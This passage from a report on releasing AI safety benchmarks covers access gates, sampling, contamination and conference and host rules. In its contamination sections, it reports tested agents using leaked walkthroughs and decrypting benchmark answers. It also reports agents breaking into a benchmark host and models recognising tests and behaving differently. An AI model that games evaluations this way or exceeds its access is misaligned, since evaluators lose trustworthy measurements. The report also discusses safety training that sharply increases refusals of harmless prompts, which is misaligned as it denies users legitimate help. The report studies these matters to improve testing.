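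Scores from a hosted test can also become outdated, and only someone with the items can update them. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) retested four models in July 2026, about two months after first testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of refusing dangerous biology requests had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's had hardly changed. If the owner of a hosted test runs each model only once, a buyer may see scores for safeguards that the developer has since replaced.

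### Five release policies

Scale AI publishes part of FORTRESS, its test of national-security risks (Scale AI, *Fortress*). BioTIER, from the non-profit SecureBio, and BioDisclose test how models handle dangerous biology requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on laboratory research tasks, some of which conceal a hazard. DualChem is a chemistry test from Scale AI and a US government centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

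| Benchmark | Size | Open to anyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 1,010 adversarial prompts | 500 prompts | The other prompts |
| BioDisclose | 480 prompts from 24 scenarios | Planned: sanitised scenarios, redacted templates, grading rules, code and pooled results | Unredacted high-risk prompts, operational details and complete harmful answers |
| BioTIER | 542 prompts | Method, risk categories, some example prompts and results | The full data, available to organisations with a record in AI safety research |
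| BioSecBench-Refusal | 107 tasks | Two example tasks | The full set |
| DualChem | 600 questions | Headline results | The questions, which Scale AI describes as held out |

These owners restrict access for different reasons. Scale AI keeps part of FORTRESS private to prevent contamination. Experienced red teamers wrote the 500 adversarial prompts that are public, so the split protects the scores much more than it limits misuse. Each prompt has a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions on whether an answer would help a wrongdoer. Anyone who copies this design should decide separately whether to publish the rubrics, because they pose the same risk as BioDisclose's lists of critical details.

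BioDisclose has the best policy of the five to imitate, because it treats each kind of file separately. Zhu and colleagues plan to publish the labels, item identifiers and scenario groupings even where they withhold the text, so outsiders can redo the statistics. Applicants for restricted files must state their research purpose, intended use, data-handling plan and relevant affiliation. Approved users must agree not to share the files or use them to make a model more capable, and they might receive only the part they need. But the policy sets no deadline for a decision and offers no appeal.

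In BioTIER, "differentiated access" means limiting who can get answers from a model, not who can get the benchmark, whose data is available on request. Developers can set these limits using each prompt's metadata on risk, topic and biological agent. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse general users on the topics of 249 prompts with catastrophic potential, answer verified scientists on the topics of another 149, and answer everyone on the remaining 144. Similar tiers would work well for releasing the files. Publishing the 144 harmless prompts wouldn't help a misuser, so contamination is the only good reason to withhold them.

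Marshall and colleagues also withhold one finding. A single topic accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models failed to refuse, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. The paper calls it only "CA-1", because naming it would tell malicious users what to ask. But a small developer without access to the data can't tell which gap to close. SecureBio could help by privately telling any developer whose model it tested what the topic is.

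In BioSecBench-Refusal, the dangerous part of a task is often in an attached file. One of the two public examples asks an agent to plan how to produce a protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by analysing the sequence file. The other asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, a request that resembles antivenom research. Redacting the prompts would do little, because they are written to look innocent.

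DualChem's questions are not public, so the word "publishes" in its headline can mislead. FedScoop reports that Scale AI tested roughly 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right, and that the best reached about 67%. Without the answer key, outsiders can't tell how many of the errors are the models' and how many come from faulty questions. The government centre is a partner and could check this, but readers would need a public account of its findings.

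Restricted tests already influence decisions about which models to release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cites three groups of biology tests in support of releasing an open-weight coding model: public tests such as WMDP, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of work directly related to harmful agents. Outsiders can rerun only the public tests, which are the least relevant to the danger, and have to trust Meta's results on the rest.

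### Refusal-500 and a more dangerous test

Suppose the group also writes Lab-100, a set of 100 questions that ask a model why a laboratory procedure with a dangerous organism failed. Specialists have written an answer key that gives the cause and the correction for each failure. Someone stuck on one of these procedures could use the key to fix it.

| File | Refusal-500 | Lab-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Card, harm policy, harness and scoring code | Open | Open, after a specialist has checked them |
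| Questions or requests | Automatic gate | Hosted, with ten harmless sample questions open |
| Grading rule or answer key | Open | Inspectors only |
| Model answers that add nothing to a web search | Automatic gate | Inspectors only |
| Model answers that are correct and hard to find | Manual gate, for people checking the judge | Inspectors only |
| Results | Open, with a verdict for every request | Total scores with their error intervals |

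The group could also defensibly publish the 500 requests openly, since the requests alone give a misuser very little. The automatic gate is useful mainly because it provides a mailing list. The group would need separate repositories for the open files, the requests with the harmless answers, and the few answers behind the manual gate.

For Lab-100, an automatic gate would be almost useless because anyone with an email address could get the key. A manual gate would be better, but each approved user would have another copy of the key, and a leak could not be undone. The group should host the test and let inspectors read the key on the group's own computers.

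Hosting Lab-100 brings problems that Refusal-500 doesn't have. A commercial judge model would need the answer key, so the group would be sending its most dangerous file to another company. The group could instead run an open-weight judge on its own machines or have specialists grade the answers. Specialists would take longer. At five minutes an answer, they would need 250 hours to grade 100 answers from each of 30 models. A group that can't pay for this could write questions about neighbouring knowledge, as WMDP does, and publish a less direct test.

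### Whether manual approval shuts out critics

Manual approval lets a benchmark's owner choose who can criticise it. BioDisclose asks for an affiliation and BioTIER asks for a track record, which a new group or an independent researcher may not have. These outsiders may also have the least reason to soften their criticism. SecureBio accepted money from several AI firms to offset BioTIER's costs, though Marshall and colleagues state that no funder influenced the prompts or analysis. The paper also promises AI developers access for testing before release, so a company whose model did badly may find it easier to inspect the test than an unaffiliated critic would.

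Hugging Face's forums have several complaints about manual approval. In *Reapply for database/model access after rejection*, an applicant believed they were rejected because their academic email address wasn't their account's main one. After they linked a .edu address, the same administrator approved their request for another model, but they couldn't reapply for the first. In *Reasonable time to wait for access request approval?*, a user who had first requested a dataset in January and completed a form on 2 February was still waiting, and was told that only the owner could help. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720, an independent researcher, asked Meta to reconsider a rejection or let them correct the form.

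These cases show that honest applicants can get stuck, but not how often this happens. Two concern models, none concerns a safety benchmark, and each gives only the applicant's side. A count of approvals by affiliation would be much better evidence, but none seems to exist.

Owners have trouble with the system too. In the forum thread *Gated Models*, the hosts of several medical models, who ask applicants for proof of ethics training, say they rejected people for errors in their forms and had no way to explain the decision on the website. Hugging Face states that applicants can see a reason of up to 200 characters if the owner sends it through the API, but the hosts found that the reason didn't appear on the applicant's page.

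Affiliation has some value as evidence because a university can confirm that a person exists and discipline them for breaking an agreement. But Marshall and colleagues, discussing access to models' answers, warn that people share credentials, impostors can fake them, and identity is much easier to verify than intent. The same problems apply to benchmark files. Requiring an affiliation will reliably exclude honest independent researchers but only sometimes exclude dishonest insiders, so owners should accept other evidence, such as published work or a referee.

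The group can make its manual gate fairer in several ways:

- Publish the criteria. Applicants can then see what to send, and others can see whether the group follows its own rules.
- Set a deadline, such as ten working days, after which a named person outside the group takes over the request. Hugging Face's access report records when each person applied and when the owner decided, so the group can also publish its median waiting time.
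- Allow appeals to someone who did not make the original decision. A rejected user can't apply again on Hugging Face, but the owner can return the request to the pending list through the API. If a form has a simple error, the group should leave the request pending and email the applicant.
- Offer a sanitised subset to everyone. BioDisclose's abstract placeholders let readers examine the structure of a prompt without learning the hazardous details.
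- Run critics' code for them. Someone who can't have the files could send a script that recalculates the reviewers' agreement, and the group could return the result.

At 20 minutes each, handling 200 requests a year would take about 67 hours, not counting appeals. A small group may be unable to meet its own deadline, which is another reason to put as few files as possible behind the manual gate.

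The objection is convincing when an owner uses manual approval for ordinary harmful requests, because approval reduces scrutiny and adds little safety. It is weaker for the Lab-100 key, which only a few people should read anyway. Who chooses the inspectors matters more for that key. If the group picks both inspectors, critics have good reason to doubt their independence, so an outside body should pick at least one.

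### How much a public sample tells outsiders

Owners who withhold most of a test often publish a few examples. These show the format and level of difficulty, but they are poor evidence about the quality of everything else. If K of a benchmark's N items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none of the faulty ones is:

P(no faulty items) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Two of BioSecBench-Refusal's 107 tasks are public. If 10 of the 107 were faulty, two tasks chosen at random would both be sound 82% of the time. The paper also uses the two public tasks as illustrations, so readers can't assume they were chosen at random.

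Two examples are also too few to show how to interpret the benchmark's main result. Wintermute and colleagues found that many systems refused legitimate research tasks at least as often as tasks with a concealed hazard. They had adapted the legitimate tasks from published research, which is full of alarming words such as "pathogen", and had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. This is a fair way to expose filters that react to keywords. But the difference in refusal rates depends on how strongly the tasks differ in wording, and an outsider would have to read many more of them to judge that.

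Much larger public samples are likely to include some of a benchmark's faulty prompts. Scale AI has published about half of the 1,010 prompts in FORTRESS. If it chose them at random and ten of the 1,010 were faulty, the chance that it published none of the ten is about 0.1%.

Refusal-500 has 12 mislabelled requests, all about illegal goods, the area where the reviewers agreed least. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, outsiders would need a random sample of 110 requests from the full set, or only 21 from the 100 requests about illegal goods. Publishing how often reviewers agreed in each area therefore helps outsiders ask for the right sample. They would still have to recognise the error, which took a lawyer in this case.

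Related prompts sometimes need to be sampled as a group rather than individually. BioDisclose has 20 versions of each of its 24 scenarios, so 20 public prompts could cover 20 scenarios or only one. This grouping also affects the uncertainty in its results. Claude Sonnet 5 gave detailed answers to 9.2% of the 480 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 6.9% to 12.1%, but Zhu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios and got 3.1% to 16.7%.

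Outsiders also need a reason to believe that a sample is random. The group could first publish a SHA-256 checksum for every item, calculated after adding a secret random string to each one so that nobody can confirm a guess at the wording. A later public lottery draw could then decide which items to reveal. Anyone could check those items and their strings against the earlier checksums, and would know that the group could not have picked its best work.

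This method suits Refusal-500, where revealing 110 requests does little harm. If 12 of Lab-100's 100 answers were wrong, outsiders would need to see 21 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The group would have to publish about a fifth of a hazardous answer key to let the public check the rest, so the inspectors have to do the checking instead.

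## Contamination: how publication spoils a test

When the Refusal-500 group publishes a request so that outsiders can check it, the models under test can also be exposed to it. Contamination is a different problem from misuse. A trivia question is harmless, but it no longer tests an agent's search skills once its answer is on a web page. A working exploit may be dangerous if misused and still be a good test item if the models have never seen it.

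Contamination and misuse also need different remedies. A warning or a strict licence may discourage a misuser but won't stop a crawler that collects training data. An automatic gate may keep the crawler out, but it won't deter someone who intends to misuse the benchmark.

Training contamination happens when a benchmark's items or answers get into the data that a developer uses to train a model. Search-time contamination happens when an agent with web access finds the items or answers online during the test, so it can affect a model's score even if the model's training ended before the benchmark existed.

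The direction of the error depends on the type of test.

| Type of test | What leaks | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | The harmful requests | The model looks safer than it is |
| Test of hazardous knowledge or ability | The answers or a worked solution | The model looks more dangerous than it is |
| Behaviour test | The scenarios | The model may recognise the test and behave well, so it looks safer than it is |

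An overestimate of danger leads to extra caution, but it can also hide a later increase in danger. If leaked answers raised an older model's score, a real increase in the next model's ability will look smaller than it was.

Models can sometimes recognise a behaviour test without having seen its scenarios. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* mentions a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real tasks with a hit rate of 0.95 in agentic scenarios. Keeping the scenarios private therefore removes only one of the clues a model can use to recognise a test.

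### Refusals learned from published requests

Suppose a developer adds the 500 public requests to a model's safety training, with a refusal as the correct response to each. The model's score on Refusal-500 rises to nearly 100%, whether it has learned to refuse harmful requests in general or only these 500. If it has learned only these 500, a request for help with fraud may succeed when the user words it differently. The score would also be the same if the model had learned to refuse anything that resembles the requests, including harmless questions.

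There is good evidence that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training a model to refuse harmful political requests. In the strongest configuration, its unsafe score on broader safety benchmarks fell from 0.2626 to 0.0014, although the training covered only that topic. But its refusal rate on XSTest, which uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. According to the paper, the safety gain can't be separated from the rise in false refusals.

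A model may learn to refuse requests because of harmless features of the requests it was trained on. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are suspicious in a safety context but ordinary in database programming. If a model instead learns to refuse only requests very similar to those in its training, the problem is harder to detect, because testers need new requests to expose it.

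Training on public safety requests can be legitimate, and JailbreakBench expresses the hope that researchers will use its files this way. Training on a benchmark becomes a problem when the developer then cites the model's score on it as evidence of how the model handles requests it has never seen. The model card should list the benchmarks used in training, and the developer should test on different ones.

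Developers can also check their training data for test items. For example, *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports that the training data for one of its comparison methods overlapped with the attack benchmarks in topic but not in exact prompts. Such checks are worth doing, but a search for exact matches misses translations and paraphrases, which can teach a model much the same thing.

A leak from one benchmark can also affect scores on others. In controlled training experiments, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added questions from one benchmark to the training data, repeating each four times. Scores on several benchmarks changed as the amount of added data varied. Refusal-500 could therefore give misleading results for a model that was trained on a similar test but not on Refusal-500 itself.

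### Labelled datasets in search results

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. These benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but their answers were online, as a safety benchmark's might be. The team logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source was a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

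The reported rate was about 3% of questions. It was about 3.4% for HLE, 1.0–1.2% for SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% for GPQA, depending on the agent. HLE and GPQA were already gated on Hugging Face, but the agents found ungated copies that other users had uploaded.

Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. They don't say outright whether this means percentage points or a relative fall, but points are much more likely, because they describe other accuracy differences in the same way and plot this one as an "accuracy difference".

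The effect on a whole score is small on either reading. For HLE, one agent had 84 flagged questions out of 2,500:

change in whole score = share of questions affected × change on those questions = 0.0336 × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points

If the 15% were relative and the agent had originally answered 40% of the flagged questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions would fall to 34%, and its overall score would drop by only 0.2 points. *Background*, from the US standards institute NIST, repeats the 15% as a fall in models' performance without mentioning that it applies only to the flagged questions. A reader could easily conclude that the leaks had added 15 points to the agents' scores.

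Half a point can still change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are close. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2% on HLE.

The rerun is the best part of the study because it compares the agents' performance on the same questions. Comparing flagged with unflagged questions can mislead, since the two groups may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged questions than on the rest, and only the rerun showed that Perplexity's Deep Research agent had benefited from the leaks.

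The study probably missed other leaks, because it looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were consistently lower than with unrestricted search. Some of the later pages may have contained copied questions, and others may just have had useful information.

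### Leaks that help and leaks that don't

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of leakage, because a search result can mention a benchmark without revealing any answers. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search returns web addresses associated with a benchmark or a site that hosts benchmark material. In question-context leakage, a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

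They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose every step they could inspect, on six medical benchmarks. They matched page addresses against a list, measured overlapping text with a program, and used another AI model to judge whether a page gave away the answer. On one benchmark that people had also labelled, this model found 83.3% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

Only leaked answers consistently helped the agent. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the researchers found leaked answers for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). The agent got about 95% of these right, compared with 84% of the questions for which it had seen only benchmark-related web addresses. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaked answers raised the overall score by about 2.5 percentage points.

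The paper's headline figure is a score inflation of up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This seems to be the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the 77 with no detected leakage (20.78%). But the researchers detected an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions. The agent got all three right, and if it had got them wrong, it would have scored 34/149, or 22.8%. The detected answer leaks therefore explain at most about two of the four points.

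The rest may come from a difference in difficulty between the groups of questions, which Wang and colleagues assume are comparable. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse when its search had returned benchmark-related addresses. It may search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to find such pages.

Even frequent leaks may barely change a score if the model can already answer the questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. On a harder test, the same leakage rate could have raised the score much more.

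### Solution contamination in hacking tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the broader term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test is meant to imitate. The information can come from the web or from the test environment. In one case, CAISI had accidentally left the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file that the agents could read.

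The challenge came from Cybench, which uses tasks from past hacking competitions. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, and CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 using online solutions and one of o3 doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair. CAISI had allowed internet access in that test so that agents could install the packages they needed.

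These cases were rare. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found them in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds because the tool that searched the logs can miss cases. They also come from models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable agents may find solutions more often. Among the models CAISI tested on Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 successfully used answers from the web.

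Whether web access is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. A real attacker can search the web, so a test of what an agent can do for an attacker should allow ordinary technical documentation. But if the agent finds a walkthrough for the exact challenge, its result is little evidence of how it would do against a system that nobody has written about. Benchmark authors should state which sources are allowed, so that teams don't compare results obtained under different rules.

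### The BrowseComp correction

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, so testers can't simply turn off web search. Its 1,266 questions come with encrypted answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's BrowseComp score in a changelog entry of 6 March, after an improved detection program flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways, using leaked material.

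Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again. The agents still solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If the company had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been 85.94%. It applied that stricter rule to the best single-agent run, where marking three flagged answers wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Rerunning the problems is fairer to the model, which may be able to find an answer honestly, but it also gives the model a second attempt at problems it may have solved only by luck the first time. A report should state which method the testers used, especially when it compares two models.

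The finding is more important than the small change in the score suggests. According to The Decoder, the model used a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face to recover the encrypted answers to two problems. It tried something similar on 16 others and failed. Anthropic does not consider this a security problem, since it had put no restrictions on the search, but it advises researchers to treat protecting the integrity of tests against models as an ongoing adversarial problem.

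The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test in July 2026 showed that the hosts of benchmarks can themselves become targets.

### Canary strings, encryption, blocklists and fresh items

Canary strings, the markers that let developers filter benchmark files out of training data, can also reveal a leak. If a model can reproduce such a string, its training data probably included at least some text containing it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, introduced a well-known canary string. Many later benchmarks included it in their own strings so that a filter for the original would catch their files too.

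It is unclear how well this has worked. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the BIG-bench string. Google's choice not to filter by canary string explains Gemini's result. The company instead looks for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without the string.

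Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concludes from the reproduced string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string isn't enough to show this, because people also quote it in blog posts and discussions, where a model can learn it without seeing any test items. A model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have trained on a copy of the benchmark without it. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which somebody had removed the string.

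A canary string is easy to add, so the group should still put one in every file of Refusal-500, including the model answers. It works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't stop an agent from finding the files during a test.

Encryption hides answers from crawlers and from people who come across the file. But if any tester can decrypt a public benchmark without asking the owner, a capable agent may be able to do so too, as the BrowseComp case shows. Keeping the key private would prevent this, but then the owner or a trusted evaluator would have to grade the answers. For Refusal-500, encryption would have to cover the requests, since a developer could train on them.

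Blocklists stop an agent from opening certain sites. They help, as the Hugging Face rerun shows, but they miss copies on unlisted sites. For HLE, Anthropic used a blocklist and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript. People then checked the flagged transcripts, and the company marked confirmed cases as wrong. A later detection program found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

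Answers can still leak when an agent is limited to trusted sources. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no detected answer leaks on 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78%. They recommend an isolated sandbox in which all agents search the same collection, so that testers can remove the benchmark's own sources. This makes comparisons fairer, but it no longer tests agents on the live web.

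Fresh items are the most direct remedy, since a model can't have memorised a request written after its training ended. But they don't stay fresh for long. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data included web pages up to May 2025, scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an annual mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspects that contamination inflated the result.

New items are also easier to produce than they used to be. Anthropic's standard refusal tests use 6,000 handwritten prompts. When recent models got nearly perfect scores on them, the company generated 140,000 harder ones, half harmful and half harmless. People still need to check the labels on at least a sample of generated requests.

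### Reading a gap between public and hidden scores

If a model does much better on a benchmark's public items than on its hidden ones, contamination is an obvious possible cause, but the hidden items may also be harder, cover different subjects or have more faulty labels. The judge may also grade the two sets differently, or the gap may be due to chance.

Anthropic's harder refusal test shows how easily a comparison can mislead, although neither of its sets was a public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 did no worse on the new harmful prompts, which were all in English, than on the standard English ones, giving harmless responses to 99.18% and 99.11% respectively. But the full standard set covered seven languages, and the model scored 99.64% on it, so comparing the two sets' overall scores makes it look as if performance fell slightly on the new prompts.

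The harmless prompts produced a much bigger gap for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrongly refused 0.09% of the standard ones and 8.50% of the new ones. Anthropic says the new prompts came with elaborate justifications, which made this model more likely to treat them as harmful. If the standard set had been public and the new one hidden, an outsider might well have blamed the gap on contamination.

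A model that can't have seen the public items helps separate these explanations. Suppose the Refusal-500 group writes 500 more requests, keeps them hidden, and tests two models. One is a recent model, Model C, and the other is the model that originally scored 86%, which finished training before the group published anything.

| | Public requests refused | Hidden requests refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
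| Model C | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Older model | 86% | 83% | 3 points |

The older model's gap of three points can't come from contamination, so the hidden requests are probably a little harder. The part of Model C's gap that still needs an explanation is:

excess gap = (98 − 88) − (86 − 83) = 7 points

With 500 requests in each set, and treating the four results as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 12 points. This is reasonable evidence of contamination, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that harder requests would lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not hold for a model scoring close to 100%. Several older models would make a better reference than one.

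The group could have avoided most of this uncertainty by writing all 1,000 requests first and choosing at random which half to publish. The two halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance. Close variants of a request should stay in the same half, or publishing one will reveal the others. With a random split, a gap of 10 points for Model C would have a 95% interval of about 7 to 13 points, and contamination would be by far the most likely explanation.

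A random split also lets developers use the public half openly. ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles and keeps others private for scoring. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public set for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize measured the model's 94% score on private puzzles, so memorised public answers can't explain the result.

The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. The hidden items may also have leaked, perhaps through the API in an earlier test. Or the model may refuse nearly everything, like the one that rejected 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, in which case only harmless requests would reveal the problem.

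## Who sets and checks the rules for releases

Most good practice in benchmark publishing is only habit. For example, no authority requires the Refusal-500 group to publish a random half of its requests, or even fill in a dataset card. Conferences, hosts and governments do enforce some rules, but each checks something different.

| Force of the rule | Example | Who checks | What happens on failure |
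|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Reporting kappa for each risk area | Any reader who cares to | Perhaps some public criticism |
| Checklist | A conference's question about safeguards | Reviewers, who read the answer | Usually nothing, if the answer is honest |
| Condition of publication | A valid metadata file, and data that reviewers can open | A program, then reviewers | Rejection, or removal from the proceedings |
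| Platform terms | A ban on malicious code | The host's staff, often after a complaint | Restricted access, deletion or a suspended account |
| Law | Copyright, privacy, export controls, bans on child sexual abuse material | Rights holders, regulators and courts | A takedown, damages, a fine or prosecution |

Platform terms and laws are the most binding rules, but they barely cover the quality of a benchmark. For example, a refusal benchmark with 12 mislabelled requests does not break any law or host's terms.

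### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

NeurIPS has the most detailed conditions of publication. For 2026, it renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" to make evaluation a subject of research in its own right. Authors had to submit their papers, data and code by 6 May, and decisions were set for 24 September.

NeurIPS asks authors to put new datasets on Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face or OpenML, or on their own site if the data need one. Each dataset must have a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields filled in. These fields should cover limitations, biases, sensitive information and evidence that the data measure what the authors claim. The social impact field must address the risk of misuse and any measures against it.

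A program checks whether the links work and the fields exist. Reviewers then judge the content, and NeurIPS tells them to report empty or placeholder text, which can lead to rejection. They may not use AI models to help with the review.

The rule on code is less clear. The call for papers requires authors to release working code if their main contribution is a reusable tool such as a benchmark suite. The reviewer instructions only "strongly encourage" code for a new benchmark, and reviewers judge whether the authors' reason for omitting it is convincing. When the main contribution is a tool, reviewers are told to check that the code is accessible and executable. Chu and colleagues had complained that reviewers don't assess code, so this instruction is progress, though reviewers may not follow it.

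Reviewers must be able to open the data without asking the authors personally, which is a problem when the material is hazardous. Kaggle and Dataverse let authors share a private preview link, but NeurIPS requires datasets on Hugging Face to be public at submission. A group that chose Hugging Face would therefore publish its files 20 weeks before the decision date. If an ethics reviewer then objected to the release, anyone could already have a copy. Kaggle's preview link is the better choice when authors have any doubt about releasing a dataset.

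NeurIPS (2026) allows gated access only as an exception. The gate must serve the public good, admit a large section of the public, work quickly and last for many years, and authors who misuse the exception risk rejection. Refusal-500's automatic gate might not qualify, since its main benefit is a mailing list. But a paper may also need an ethics review because it lacks a gate, as in the conference's example of a child-safety dataset without appropriate gated access.

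Authors may keep a held-out set private, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution. This rule works for a version of Refusal-500 with half its requests hidden. Lab-100, the hosted test of dangerous laboratory knowledge, would have only ten harmless questions to publish as a dataset. The group could still submit a paper on its testing method, but academics who need publications have a reason to prefer a more open design, even when a closed one would be safer.

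After acceptance, authors must make the data and code public by the deadline for the final version. NeurIPS can remove a paper from the proceedings if they miss that deadline or change the data enough to invalidate the reviews. Authors who discover a hazardous item during this period should take it down and tell the chairs at once, because an unexplained change could look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

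### The safeguards question and KaliBench

Every NeurIPS paper also includes a checklist. In question 11, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. In its guidance, NeurIPS mentions usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters, and asks authors to make a good-faith effort. It tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject the paper.

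*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It tests whether models can turn a plain-English request into the right command for one of 1,642 tools on Kali Linux, an operating system for security work. It has 8,504 pairs of requests and commands, 5,000 for testing and 3,504 for training. The paper's answer to question 11 is "Yes", followed by one sentence that refers to an ethical statement in the appendix.

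The statement describes a non-commercial licence, a restriction to research and guidelines for responsible use. According to the statement, the benchmark adds no new threat because the commands come from public manuals and each is a single step, with no plan for a whole attack. The data are on Hugging Face and the code is on GitHub.

That argument is reasonable, since a person who can read a manual gains little from one correct command. But the statement doesn't address the risk that someone could use the training data to improve a small model that runs on a private computer without a provider's safety restrictions. The paper reports that after training on KaliBench, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote exactly the right command 32.2% of the time, up from 19.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, did so 33.0% of the time. Claude Opus 5 answered only 3,675 of the 5,000 requests,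 and Li and colleagues suspect that providers' safety restrictions explain such missing answers.

KaliBench is not necessarily dangerous, since a command that is right a third of the time is a modest help and defenders use the same tools. Still, a "Yes" establishes little. A reviewer can confirm that the licence and the guidelines exist, but neither would stop a criminal. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* likewise accepts a non-commercial licence, a gate or a usage agreement as a measure against misuse, although only a gate makes downloading harder.

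A more useful answer would name the most hazardous file, describe who might misuse it and compare it with what that person already has. KaliBench could have compared its trained 8-billion-parameter model with the untrained base model when the latter can look up the manuals. When given the documentation, the base model got 67.2% of commands right and the trained version got 69.4%. On that comparison, the training data add very little for anyone who gives the model the manuals, which is a much better defence of the release than the licence.

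Automated checking of checklist answers has limits too. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model compared NeurIPS papers with their checklists and showed the results only to the authors. Most authors who responded found the assistant useful, but invented justifications could mislead it. It also read only what the authors had written, so it couldn't check whether an access gate works.

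### What the hosts allow and remove

GitHub has the clearest rule for security researchers. It expressly permits material that serves both attack and defence, and assumes that people post it with good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers use the site itself to deliver malware, GitHub may restrict a file. It usually does this by requiring a login, removes the file only as a last resort, and tries to contact the owner.

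Hugging Face leaves itself more discretion. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' terms, lists absolute bans on sexual material involving minors and on illegal content. Users must also reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could help generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror content. Malicious code is restricted content, which ConductAtlas says is subject to immediate action. Hugging Face can also act case by case on material outside the listed categories, under a clause that ConductAtlas says sets no criteria or notice period.

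A plain list of harmful requests should cause little difficulty under these rules, but a working exploit might cause problems, even in a benchmark meant for defenders. Researchers releasing a benchmark that includes one should get Hugging Face's written agreement or keep the exploit on GitHub.

Instead of deleting a model that users report as high-risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the owner to make it private, put it behind a gate or disable access. The best-known case is GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. In 2022, before Hugging Face had a content policy, its staff disabled the features that made the model easy to try, and later blocked all access to it.

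A report can itself spread hazardous information if it is public. mzcool's report *Legal issue(s)*, which accused a dataset's collector of breaking privacy laws, appeared as a public discussion on the dataset's page. According to ConductAtlas, reports are subject to the content policy like any other post. Someone who finds a dangerous answer in a benchmark should therefore give the item number without quoting the answer, or write to the private address on the dataset's card if there is one.

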